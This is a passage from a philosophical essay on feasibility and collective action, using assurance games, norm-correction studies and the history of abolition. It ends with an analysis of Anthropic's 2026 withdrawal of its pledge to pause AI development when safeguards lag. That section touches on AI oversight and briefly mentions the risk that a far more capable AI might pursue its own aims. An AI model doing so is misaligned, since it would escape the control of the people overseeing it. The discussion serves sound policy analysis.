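These duties may never end. If Rosa must run every campaign that uses 20 units and gains 40, and there are hundreds of worthwhile reforms, she will have to keep going until she has nothing left. A second campaign for sick leave might raise the chance of success only from 5% to 6%, which would give her a reason to stop campaigning for that law, but she could then start on the next reform.

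Peter Singer's early work on poverty raised the same difficulty. He argued that people must give to the poor until giving more would leave the givers almost as badly off as those they help. Lichtenberg contrasts two responses to such demands. Robert Goodin thinks that if moral demands depended on what people are prepared to do, bad behaviour would become excusable once enough people did it. Lichtenberg thinks that the demands of a morality meant to guide action must depend partly on what we can reasonably expect of ordinary people. She also notes that saying someone "ought" to do something may mean only that they have a good moral reason to do it, not that they are required to.

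Rosa could therefore have a duty to do a fair amount for reform, and good reason, but no duty, to do more. How much she has to do is vague, but so is the duty to help people in need, and few people conclude that nobody has that duty.

A second objection is that the transition may do too much harm. According to Southwood, the philosopher Juha Räikkä holds that a goal is feasible only if people can achieve it without undue costs, including moral ones. Suppose the sick leave law would do 600 units of harm while firms adjusted, because some small ones would close. The law would then be worth 400 units overall. Raising its chance of passing by four percentage points would gain only 16 units, which is less than the campaign costs, so a campaign that would otherwise be worthwhile would not be.

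Southwood rejects this view because a course of action with severe drawbacks may still deserve consideration if every alternative has worse ones. In a study he conducted with Matthew Lindauer, people tended to resist calling proposals with serious drawbacks feasible, but this resistance could disappear when the drawbacks were made explicit. This suggests that they had been using "infeasible" partly to convey that a proposal's drawbacks were too great.

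Considering costs separately from feasibility lets Rosa ask whether phasing in the law or compensating small firms would reduce the harm. If her opponents call the law infeasible, that question may never come up. Räikkä himself was concerned about how people use such words, and Lawford-Smith quotes his remark that there has always been a tendency to reject new suggestions as "impossible" or "utopian".

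Some harms are hard to weigh against later benefits. Gilabert accepts that it can be wrong to violate some people's basic rights now for the sake of greater justice later. He thinks painful choices are less troubling when the people who will live with the consequences make them, so he favours giving everyone a real say in the transition. That is less reassuring for a minority who vote against a change and then bear most of its burdens.

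Steps towards an ideal may also make things worse if nobody ever reaches it. Amartya Sen, whom Gilabert discusses, observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. A society could likewise move closer to an ideal in some respects and become worse overall. Gilabert replies that we can use the principles behind the ideal to judge which similarities matter. This helps people compare societies, but they still risk taking a step that is worthwhile only if another follows.

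Gilabert gives a good example of that risk. Celeste's party could join an alliance now and achieve modest reforms, but the stronger party in the alliance would then make deeper ones very unlikely. Or she could stay out and try to lead an alliance after the next election. Suppose that joining is worth 50 units, deep reform is worth 100, and staying out without ever achieving deep reform is worth 30. If staying out gives a probability *p* of deep reform, its expected value is 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which is greater than 50 only when *p* is greater than 2/7, or about 29%.

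At a probability of 40%, staying out is worth 58 units, so Celeste should not join. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that staying out will lead to a catastrophe worth −500, which leaves a 55% chance that nothing much happens. Staying out is then worth 40 + 16.5 − 25 = 31.5 units, and she should join. Gilabert recognises that a transition may get stuck halfway or lead to catastrophe, and he wants people to consider these possibilities when they decide. The objection therefore applies to pursuing an ideal without considering what happens if the attempt fails, which he does not recommend.

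A government can misuse its dynamic duty to make a goal feasible as an excuse for delay, because it can always say that conditions are not yet right. This duty does not cancel duties that the government can fulfil now. If parliament ought to guarantee ten days of sick leave but can guarantee only two this year, its efforts to make ten possible do not excuse it for withholding the two.

Not every activity that a government calls preparation fulfils a dynamic duty. If a minister cannot introduce a land tax without a register of landowners, repeatedly commissioning studies of whether the register would be useful does not make the tax any more feasible. Voters can reasonably ask him how much of the register will exist by next year. If he completes it and still refuses to introduce the tax, he will have to give them a different reason.

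## How beliefs and pressure change what a group can do

Rosa's mistaken belief about parliament did not change how its members would have voted if she had asked them. But suppose all the members had privately favoured the sick leave law and kept quiet because each thought the others opposed it. The law might then have failed only because everyone expected it to. When people act on what they expect of one another, a group may be unable to do something because its members believe it can't.

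### Two boats in a bay

Suppose two fishing boats share a bay. Each captain can fish at the start of the season, when the fish are small, or wait a month until they are fully grown. A captain who fishes early brings home a catch worth 3 whatever the other does. If both wait, each brings home a catch worth 4. But if only one waits, the other boat scatters the shoal and the captain who waited gets nothing.

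Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each captain prefers to wait if he is confident enough that the other will. If the other waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so waiting is better only when *p* is greater than 3/4. Whiff and Poof faced the same kind of problem with a lower threshold.

If each captain thinks the other is 60% likely to wait, waiting is worth only 2.4, so both race, and each seems to have been right to doubt the other. If each had thought 80%, waiting would have been worth 3.2, so both would have waited, and each would have seemed right to trust the other. The fish and the captains' wishes are the same in both cases, so years of racing are poor evidence that the captains would keep racing if they trusted each other.

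An outsider's prediction can have the same effect. If the harbour master announces that no captain here will ever wait, and the captains believe him, they will race, and he will have helped to make his own prediction accurate. On Estlund's account of ability, the captains could have waited together all along. On Stemplowska's account, waiting together may become feasible only once each captain has good reason to expect the other to wait.

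In a second bay, a captain who races while the other waits takes nearly all the fish, a catch worth 5. If both race, they ruin the stock and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one captain's catch in each bay.

| | Assurance game, other waits | Assurance game, other races | Prisoner's dilemma, other waits | Prisoner's dilemma, other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He waits | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
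| He races | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In the second bay, racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, while waiting is still worth 4*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so a captain should race even if he is certain that the other will wait. Both captains would prefer waiting together to racing together, but trust can't make waiting the better choice for either of them unless the payoffs change.

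Suppose the harbour fines a captain 2 units for racing while the other waits. His payoff from doing so falls from 5 to 3. If *p* is the probability that the other waits, racing is now worth 1 + 2*p*, and waiting is better when *p* is greater than 1/2. The fine has turned the dilemma into an assurance game, so the captains still need some trust that the other will wait. If the harbour fined every captain who raced, waiting would be better by 1 whatever the other did, and trust would not matter.

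Repeated seasons can partly replace a fine as a deterrent to racing. If racing once makes the other captain race in every later season, a captain who races gains 1 this season and loses 3 in each later one. Waiting is then at least as good for him as racing if each season is at least 25% likely to lead to another, but only if he expects the other captain to wait for as long as he does.

It can be hard to tell which bay a real rivalry resembles. A captain who says he would gladly wait if the other did may be truthfully describing an assurance game. But a captain in the second bay has a reason to say the same thing, since he gains if the other believes him and waits.

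### A crowd of a hundred

Granovetter (1978), a sociologist, studied larger groups in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example is joining a riot. A few people would riot alone, while respectable citizens, who have more to lose from an arrest, might join only if nearly everyone else already had.

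In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

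If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw the two crowds would probably think the first was full of violent people and the second was peaceful apart from one vandal, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

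So it is risky to infer what a group could do from what it did, or even from an accurate survey of its average member. But real groups may be less sensitive to small differences in thresholds than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave can reduce that sensitivity. For example, if one of the people with threshold 2 joins the lone vandal on a whim, the other person with that threshold will follow, and the riot will still spread to everyone.

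Pressure also changes people's thresholds. If the police stop making arrests, people will join a riot after fewer others have joined, and if employers start dismissing rioters, they will wait for more. A campaign can therefore change what a crowd does by changing the risks of joining, even if it changes nobody's opinion about the cause.

### What people hide from one another

The captains and the rioters can see what others do but not what they want, which people often have reasons to hide. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for cases where social pressure leads people to express preferences in public that differ from their private ones. One of his subjects was the late Soviet regime, which many people opposed while believing that others supported it. If everyone hides their opposition, a government that is about to fall may look as secure as a stable one.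 This helps explain why revolutions can surprise even the people who take part in them.

Psychologists call the resulting mistake pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly think most others disagree. In 1968, for instance, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

Telling people privately what others think may not be enough to correct this. Suppose the harbour master tells each captain in the first bay, in confidence, that the other would like to wait. Each now knows that the other is willing in principle, but not that the other has heard the same about him, so each may still fear that the other will race out of distrust. If the harbour master tells them both in the same room, that doubt disappears. Each knows that both are willing, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This is common knowledge,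 and it is why a public meeting can achieve more than many private conversations. The captains don't strictly need full common knowledge, because each only has to become more than 75% confident that the other will wait.

### Saudi husbands

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether correcting such a mistake changes behaviour. In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for guessing accurately how many of the others agreed, but about three-quarters guessed too low.

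They then told half of the men, chosen at random, the true number for their group. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and a job-matching service for his wife. Of the men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. In the uninformed group, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, and 1% said their wives had been to an interview. In the informed group, these figures were 16% and 6%. More of the informed men's wives also had a job outside the home, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

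The men might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and asked half of them in a way that hid their individual answers. These men said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and some of the lists included the statement about women working. Comparing the counts from lists with and without it put support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

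In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women the choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. Telling women that 82% of young married men supported women's work raised that share by 15 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that false beliefs about other people can hold back a practice that most people privately accept. They are weaker evidence about what people can do only together. A woman can take a job even if none of her neighbours does, so nobody in Riyadh was in quite the position of the two captains. About two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card, which suggests that fear of other men's disapproval was far from the only obstacle.

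*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University that largely replicated the underestimation, though the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. Cameron, Contreras Suarez and Setyonaluri (2024) found in *Leveraging Women’s Views to Influence Gender Norms around Women Working* that people in Indonesia estimated men's support for working mothers fairly accurately but underestimated women's. Telling some participants in a survey of 4,478 people about women's true level of support raised the share who chose a career mentoring course over a shopping voucher from 34% to 43%.

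That looks like the Saudi result, but the explanation must be at least partly different. The information had much the same effect on Indonesians who had overestimated women's support as on those who had underestimated it, and it cannot have worked on the overestimators by showing them that support was higher than they thought. Perhaps hearing that most women approved was persuasive in itself, or made people think of an option they had not considered.

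### Support for climate action

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said they would, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would, and the average guess was below the true share in every country. For each percentage point higher that people guessed, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to give themselves.

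This is what we would expect if climate action were an assurance game and many people were waiting for others to act. But the correlation does not show that raising someone's estimate would make her more willing, because people may also base their estimates of others on their own willingness. To find out, researchers have to change people's estimates and see whether their willingness changes.

In an early experiment reported by The Nation (2025), Americans guessed that 61% of people thought citizens should try to fight the climate crisis. Telling them that the true figure was 79% raised their donations by $16 per person. Tests elsewhere have mostly been less encouraging. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how common pro-climate views were. Telling them the true figures was largely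 ineffective, though it may have made them slightly more willing to express their opinions.

The test most relevant to feasibility is in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, by Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues. They surveyed 2,801 Germans before the 2021 election and showed half of them real polls in which large majorities supported climate policies. Immediately afterwards, these people rated three of four proposed climate laws as more likely to pass, by 0.09 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. About two weeks later, they still gave slightly higher estimates of public support, but they no longer rated the laws as more likely to pass. The polls had no detectable effect on their own opinions or on plans such as flying less.

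The treatment was unlikely to have much effect on Germans, since on average they had not underestimated support much. But the polls also did not change the policy preferences of Germans who had started with low estimates.

*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, raises a more basic doubt. They ran five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States and looked at what people did as well as what they said. In the first experiment, according to Milligan (2026) in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, 37% of participants said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed that 34% would be willing and 23% would donate, so they slightly underestimated other people's willingness and greatly overestimated how many would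 donate.

Tiede and colleagues think both errors may have the same cause. People who are unsure of a proportion tend to guess nearer the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. If so, an underestimate need not mean that anyone is hiding an opinion. Some of the Saudi men's error could have the same explanation, because 87% is a large majority. Bursztyn and colleagues found the largest errors among men who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives. This fits the idea that opinions stay hidden when people don't discuss them, but men who rarely discuss a subject also have less information to base a guess on. Either way, the Saudi experiment shows that correcting the error changed what men did, because the researchers randomly chose who received the correction.

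In their last two experiments, Tiede and colleagues told some people that 68% were willing to donate and others that only 4% had donated. The first message increased people's stated willingness to donate, but neither message had an obvious effect on actual donations. Corrections can also do harm when people have been too optimistic. In another experiment, information about the true level of support for a carbon tax reduced donations among those who had overestimated it.

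Informing people may have worked in Riyadh and failed in these studies because different things were stopping them. Many of the Saudi men apparently wanted their wives to be able to work but feared what others would think, and learning that others approved removed that fear. A donor to WWF usually has little disapproval to fear. Giving costs her money, and she enjoys almost the same climate whether she gives or not, so her position is closer to the second bay than to the first. Good news about other people's opinions would probably not change her decision much. This is a conjecture, since the studies also differed in country, message and outcome.

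### A minority that does not give up

Some people can also change the expectations of others by behaving differently until the others notice. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. They earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name.

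The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same new name. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the others had adopted the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, most or all of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

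A quarter of a group can win over the rest because participants know only what their own recent partners have typed. Anyone who wants to match her partner should use the majority's name, but by chance someone will occasionally meet several members of the minority in a short time and conclude that the new name is safer. While she uses it, her partners meet it more often too. Such people soon switch back if the minority is small, but if it is large enough, they convert others first.

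Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their theoretical model, it rises if people remember more of their past encounters, and earlier studies of social change had proposed figures from 10% to 40%. The task was also unusually favourable to change because nobody cared which name the group used. People who profit from an existing arrangement have a reason to resist however many others switch. The experiment is therefore evidence about assurance games, in which people mainly want to match each other. It doesn't show that a committed quarter of the captains could end racing in the second bay, where each captain would gain by racing while others waited.

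### The end of the British slave trade

In May 1787, twelve men formed a committee in London to end the British trade in enslaved Africans. They targeted the trade rather than slavery itself, largely because they thought Parliament would never agree to free people whom planters claimed as property. Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, after people's beliefs and Britain's interests had changed and campaigners had put pressure on Parliament.

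The committee first tried to change what people believed about the slave trade. The trade's defenders said it trained sailors for the navy, but Thomas Clarkson, one of the committee's twelve members, collected records in the slave ports showing that it killed sailors in large numbers. The committee also distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly captives were packed.

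People then learned about each other's opinions through petitions. About 100 petitions reached Parliament in 1788, and the one from Manchester had more than 10,000 signatures. Someone who had privately disliked the trade could now see that thousands of others did too and had said so openly. In that respect, a petition resembles an announcement to both captains in the same room.

Petitions also put pressure on members of Parliament, though most signatories could not vote. In 1791, the House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. Over the following winter, campaigners organised a boycott of slave-grown sugar and gathered 519 petitions with roughly 390,000 signatures. In April 1792, the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually, so members could satisfy the petitioners without giving up anything at once. The House of Lords then delayed the measure, and it never took effect.

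The pressure soon collapsed. After the French Revolution and the outbreak of war with France in 1793, popular campaigning looked disloyal, and in 1795 Parliament restricted public meetings. People could have stopped campaigning against the slave trade without changing their minds about it. Joining in had become riskier, which raised their thresholds for doing so. An abolition bill still came within four votes of passing the Commons in 1796.

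Interests changed later. Opponents of abolition had always argued that France would take over whatever trade Britain gave up, so Britain would lose money and no African would benefit. This was much less convincing by 1806, after formerly enslaved people had driven the French out of Saint-Domingue, once France's richest colony, and the British navy had won at Trafalgar. The lawyer James Stephen devised a bill to stop British traders from supplying enslaved people to enemy and captured colonies. Ministers could defend it as a way to win the war, and planters in the older British colonies had little reason to object, since it hurt their competitors. It passed in 1806 and probably ended more than half of the British trade. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, favoured abolition, and a general ban passed the Commons in 1807 by 283 votes to 16.

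Historians disagree about how much economic interests had changed. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the West Indian sugar economy was declining, so abolition cost Britain little. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and that Britain acted against its economic interest. If Drescher is right, the changes that helped abolition were mainly military and political.

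The largest petitions came fifteen years before the ban, and no campaign of similar size came just before the vote of 1807, so petitioning was not its immediate cause. The war explains the timing better, but it does not explain why a group of politicians already wanted abolition and had a bill ready when their chance came. The earlier campaign probably explains that, and the people who kept the question alive through the 1790s were doing what Gilabert's dynamic duties would require. All three changes seem to have contributed, though one case cannot show how much each did.

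### A larger petition that failed

The Chartists also petitioned Parliament. From 1838, they demanded the vote for all men and five other reforms, including a secret ballot and pay for members of Parliament. Their 1839 petition had about 1.3 million signatures, and the Commons voted 235 to 46 against considering it. In 1842, they returned with more than 3 million signatures, over eight times as many as the abolitionists had gathered in 1792 from a population about half the size. They lost again, by 287 votes to 49. A third attempt collapsed in 1848, when the organisers claimed over 5 million signatures but clerks found fewer than 2 million, including some obvious forgeries, and the movement then faded.

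The Chartists' demands explain this failure better than ignorance of their public support does, because everyone could see that the support was enormous. Most members of Parliament could vote against the slave trade without losing much themselves, but the Charter would have taken away their control over who elected them. Publicity could not make them welcome that loss, and the Chartists had no other way to make refusing worse for them than agreeing.

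In Denmark, by contrast, the government announced in 1792, without any mass petition, that it would end its own slave trade from 1803. So petitions were neither necessary to end a slave trade nor sufficient to win the vote.

Someone who studies only successful campaigns cannot tell whether a tactic helped. Suppose that ten campaigns succeeded and eight of them used mass petitions. If there were 100 campaigns altogether and 80 used petitions, the success rate was 10% both with petitions (8 of 80) and without them (2 of 20), so petitions made no visible difference. If only 40 of the 100 used petitions, the rates were 20% with them and about 3% without. The ten successes are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information about the 90 failures, and far fewer books are written about failed campaigns.

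The same bias makes hard goals look easier than they are. Parliament's ban on the slave trade in 1807 shows that it was able to ban the trade then, but not that it could have done so in 1787, or that a similar campaign against another profitable trade would have a good chance of success.

Failures can mislead people too. Five of the six Chartist demands were law by 1918, so anyone who declared them impossible in 1848 would have been right only in the short term. The historical record also leaves out campaigns that nobody began because everyone thought them hopeless. The twelve men in London may have been right that Parliament would not have ended slavery itself in the 1790s, but they did not ask it to, and their success against the slave trade does not show whether it would have.

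## The claim that one AI developer cannot meet safety demands alone

Some companies that build advanced AI systems make their own restraint on safety depend on their rivals' restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, withdrew a commitment to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. It argued that one developer cannot keep the risk from AI low while its rivals carry on. The principle that ought implies can would release Anthropic from the demand only if Anthropic were unable to meet it, and most of the things "we can't do this alone" can mean do not describe an inability.

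### Safeguards first, or a pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model became capable enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run it. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

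The commitments also covered what would happen if the safeguards were not ready in time. In that case, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the second version in October 2024, described the company's "core commitment" as not training or deploying models without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" to that effect.

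Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, show how Anthropic widened its policy's exception for reckless rivals. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then invest significantly in urging the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

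### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of AI that could automate the work of large research teams make a strong argument that even states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own, more modest plan for that stage is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test how its models behave and publish the findings. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

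Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025, but it no longer promised to stop if it could not add stronger ones in time. Instead it promised to produce a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which are not hard commitments, and Anthropic reports whether it has met them. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

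The new policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. The table compares them with the commitments in the second version.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until its safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
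| Strong evidence that all those with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its safeguards are adequate | Delay until it at least matches their safeguards |
| One is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Too little to tell | Delay until its safeguards are adequate | No commitment to delay |

The last row may matter most, because developers often know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information it needs. The second version required delay even when there was doubt about rivals, but the third doesn't require it until that doubt is gone. If every developer adopted the third version's terms, each could wait for strong evidence about the others, and none would have to delay.

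Later versions changed this only slightly. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the commitments about competitors do not apply. These provisions may soon matter. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has.

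### Security that is out of reach

Anthropic's clearest claim that it cannot meet a safety demand concerns protecting model weights from theft. It cites a report by RAND, an American research institute. RAND's SL5 security standard aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

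If RAND is right, then on Vranas's or Streumer's view no AI company is now obligated to have SL5 security. But the old policy required Anthropic either to have adequate safeguards or not to train and deploy the model, and a company can always comply by not training it. Suppose a driver ought to have his brakes repaired or leave his car at home. If no garage can repair them this week, he has to leave the car at home, because that is now the only way to do what he ought to do.

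Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, does not deny this. He thought Anthropic might reach the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to resist state-backed attackers by then except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. So he is claiming that Anthropic cannot reach this level of security while it continues to develop AI quickly. A critic of the revision could accept this claim and conclude that Anthropic should slow down.

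The example also shows less than it seems to about the standards Anthropic has set aside. Anthropic's industry recommendations mention SL4, the level below SL5, and Williams and Freund note that its earlier commitments on future security also included SL4. Even if SL5 is impossible, SL4 may not be. Anthropic says only that the stronger safeguards "might prove outright impossible" without collective action.

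RAND's judgement is also about the present. A company that cannot reach SL5 now can still do research that brings it closer and ask a government for help, as Gilabert's dynamic duties would require. Anthropic accepts part of this, and by April 2026 it had started the security projects promised in its first roadmap.

Karnofsky's second example concerns knowledge. He says nobody can yet be confident of making it very unlikely that an AI far more capable than people would pursue its own aims. That may well be true, and no amount of money would fix it quickly, but it is no reason to think that a developer can't refrain from building such a system.

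### What a pause would cost

Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing, so it presumably thinks a pause is possible. It objects partly to the cost. Karnofsky did not think that slowing down as much as the old policy implied would be a good idea for Anthropic on the merits. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". He says that he does not value business goals for their own sake, but that rules with large costs and modest benefits provoke a backlash and lose credibility.

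An action can be expensive and still be possible. Even if undue costs make a goal infeasible, as Räikkä thinks, somebody has to decide which costs are undue by comparing them with the harm that a pause might prevent. A chemical company that cannot afford to dispose of its waste safely is still not permitted to pour it into a river, even if the company has to close as a result.

The comparison is fair only if the danger is serious, and in February 2026 Karnofsky thought the catastrophic risk from the AI systems of the time was not high. He also argued that the evidence is rarely as clear as the old policy assumed. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after paying for a large laboratory trial, the company still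 could not tell whether the risk was high. A company that paused at the first sign of danger might therefore give up a great deal without preventing any harm.

This is a reasonable objection to a rule that triggers a pause too early. It concerns how much risk justifies how much sacrifice, and people who would bear the risk without having agreed to it may judge that differently from people who would bear the business costs. Some critics also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to gain financially from the company's growth. That is a reason for someone else to check their estimate of the risk, though it does not make the estimate wrong.

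### Pausing while others go on

Anthropic's first argument is about consequences. If one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This might make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

This argument switches between two possible obligations. The first is to keep the risk from AI low worldwide. No single company can do that, so if ought implies can, no single company is obligated to. The second is for Anthropic not to add to the risk by training or deploying dangerous models. Anthropic can meet this obligation by pausing. According to the introduction to version 3.0, the old policy aimed to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers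 did. Anthropic's inability to make the world safe therefore does not show that it could not keep its old commitment.

Keeping a commitment to pause alone might still be a mistake. Anthropic argues that a lone pause is harmful, which would make it like Slice cutting the patient open when Patch will not stitch the wound. Critics think it is more like a factory refusing to pour waste into a river that others pollute.

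Suppose there are three developers, whose chances of causing a catastrophe are independent. The careful one has a 2% chance and each of the other two has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 11.6%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%. But suppose the careful developer's research and example had been holding its rivals' risk down. If stopping raised each rival's chance from 5% to more than about 6%, the overall chance would be higher than before.

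So the argument could be sound, but it needs evidence that a developer's continued presence makes its rivals at least that much safer. Anthropic has some evidence of this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months, and governments later required companies to publish such frameworks. But a leading developer may also make its rivals less safe by giving them somebody to race against. One critic objected that "cautious" is not a permanent quality of a company. If a cautious developer keeps up with an incautious one by moving as fast as it does, it starts to lose the caution that was supposed to justify staying in the race.

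Karnofsky also denies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all prefer a joint pause to a race. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If these companies would rather race even when everyone else is willing to stop, reassurance will not change their minds, and only something like a law could.

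### Predicting that nobody will pause

Some defences of the revision rest on a forecast of what companies will do. Karnofsky thinks companies are not planning to take such costly steps on their own, whatever their policies say. Williams and Freund, who are more critical of the change, had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

The forecast may be accurate, but it describes unwillingness rather than inability. Estlund's Bill will never take his rubbish to the kerb, but he still ought to. A legislator or other outsider can reasonably plan on the assumption that no company will stop voluntarily. But when Anthropic's executives predict whether their own company will pause, they are predicting a decision that is partly theirs, like the Pecunian voter who predicts her own reluctance.

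A forecast can still be a good reason not to make a promise. Professor Procrastinate should perhaps decline the review if he will never write it, and a company that will not pause should perhaps not say that it will. Williams and Freund reason this way about Anthropic, which could have kept its commitment and paused, or kept it and used the exception when the time came. The second option would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer that Anthropic dropped the commitment openly and explained why. Their reasoning supports keeping the document honest, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic ought to pause if its models become dangerous. Similarly, the professor could be honest with the editor and still have been obliged to be more diligent.

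### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Even if developers have no general duty to pause alone, Anthropic may have taken on such a duty by promising to do so. Unlike a debtor without money, it cannot claim to be unable to keep its promise, because the promise concerned its own conduct, which it still controls.

Many people thought Anthropic had made a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others said people had chosen careers because of the commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between developers and governments harder. He also thanks the company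 for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promises.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He helped develop the idea for them in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, and hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards, give regulators something to copy and build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause in case others rushed ahead. Karnofsky has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, though he wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

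The escape clause is only a partial defence, because Anthropic did not use it and said the situation it was meant for had not arisen. Under METR's proposal, a company using the clause would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed clearer evidence than anybody is likely to have. Still, rewriting the policy beforehand spared Anthropic such an announcement. Karnofsky considered keeping the old rules until the company needed the clause, and did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he believed the rules were already distorting its safety work.

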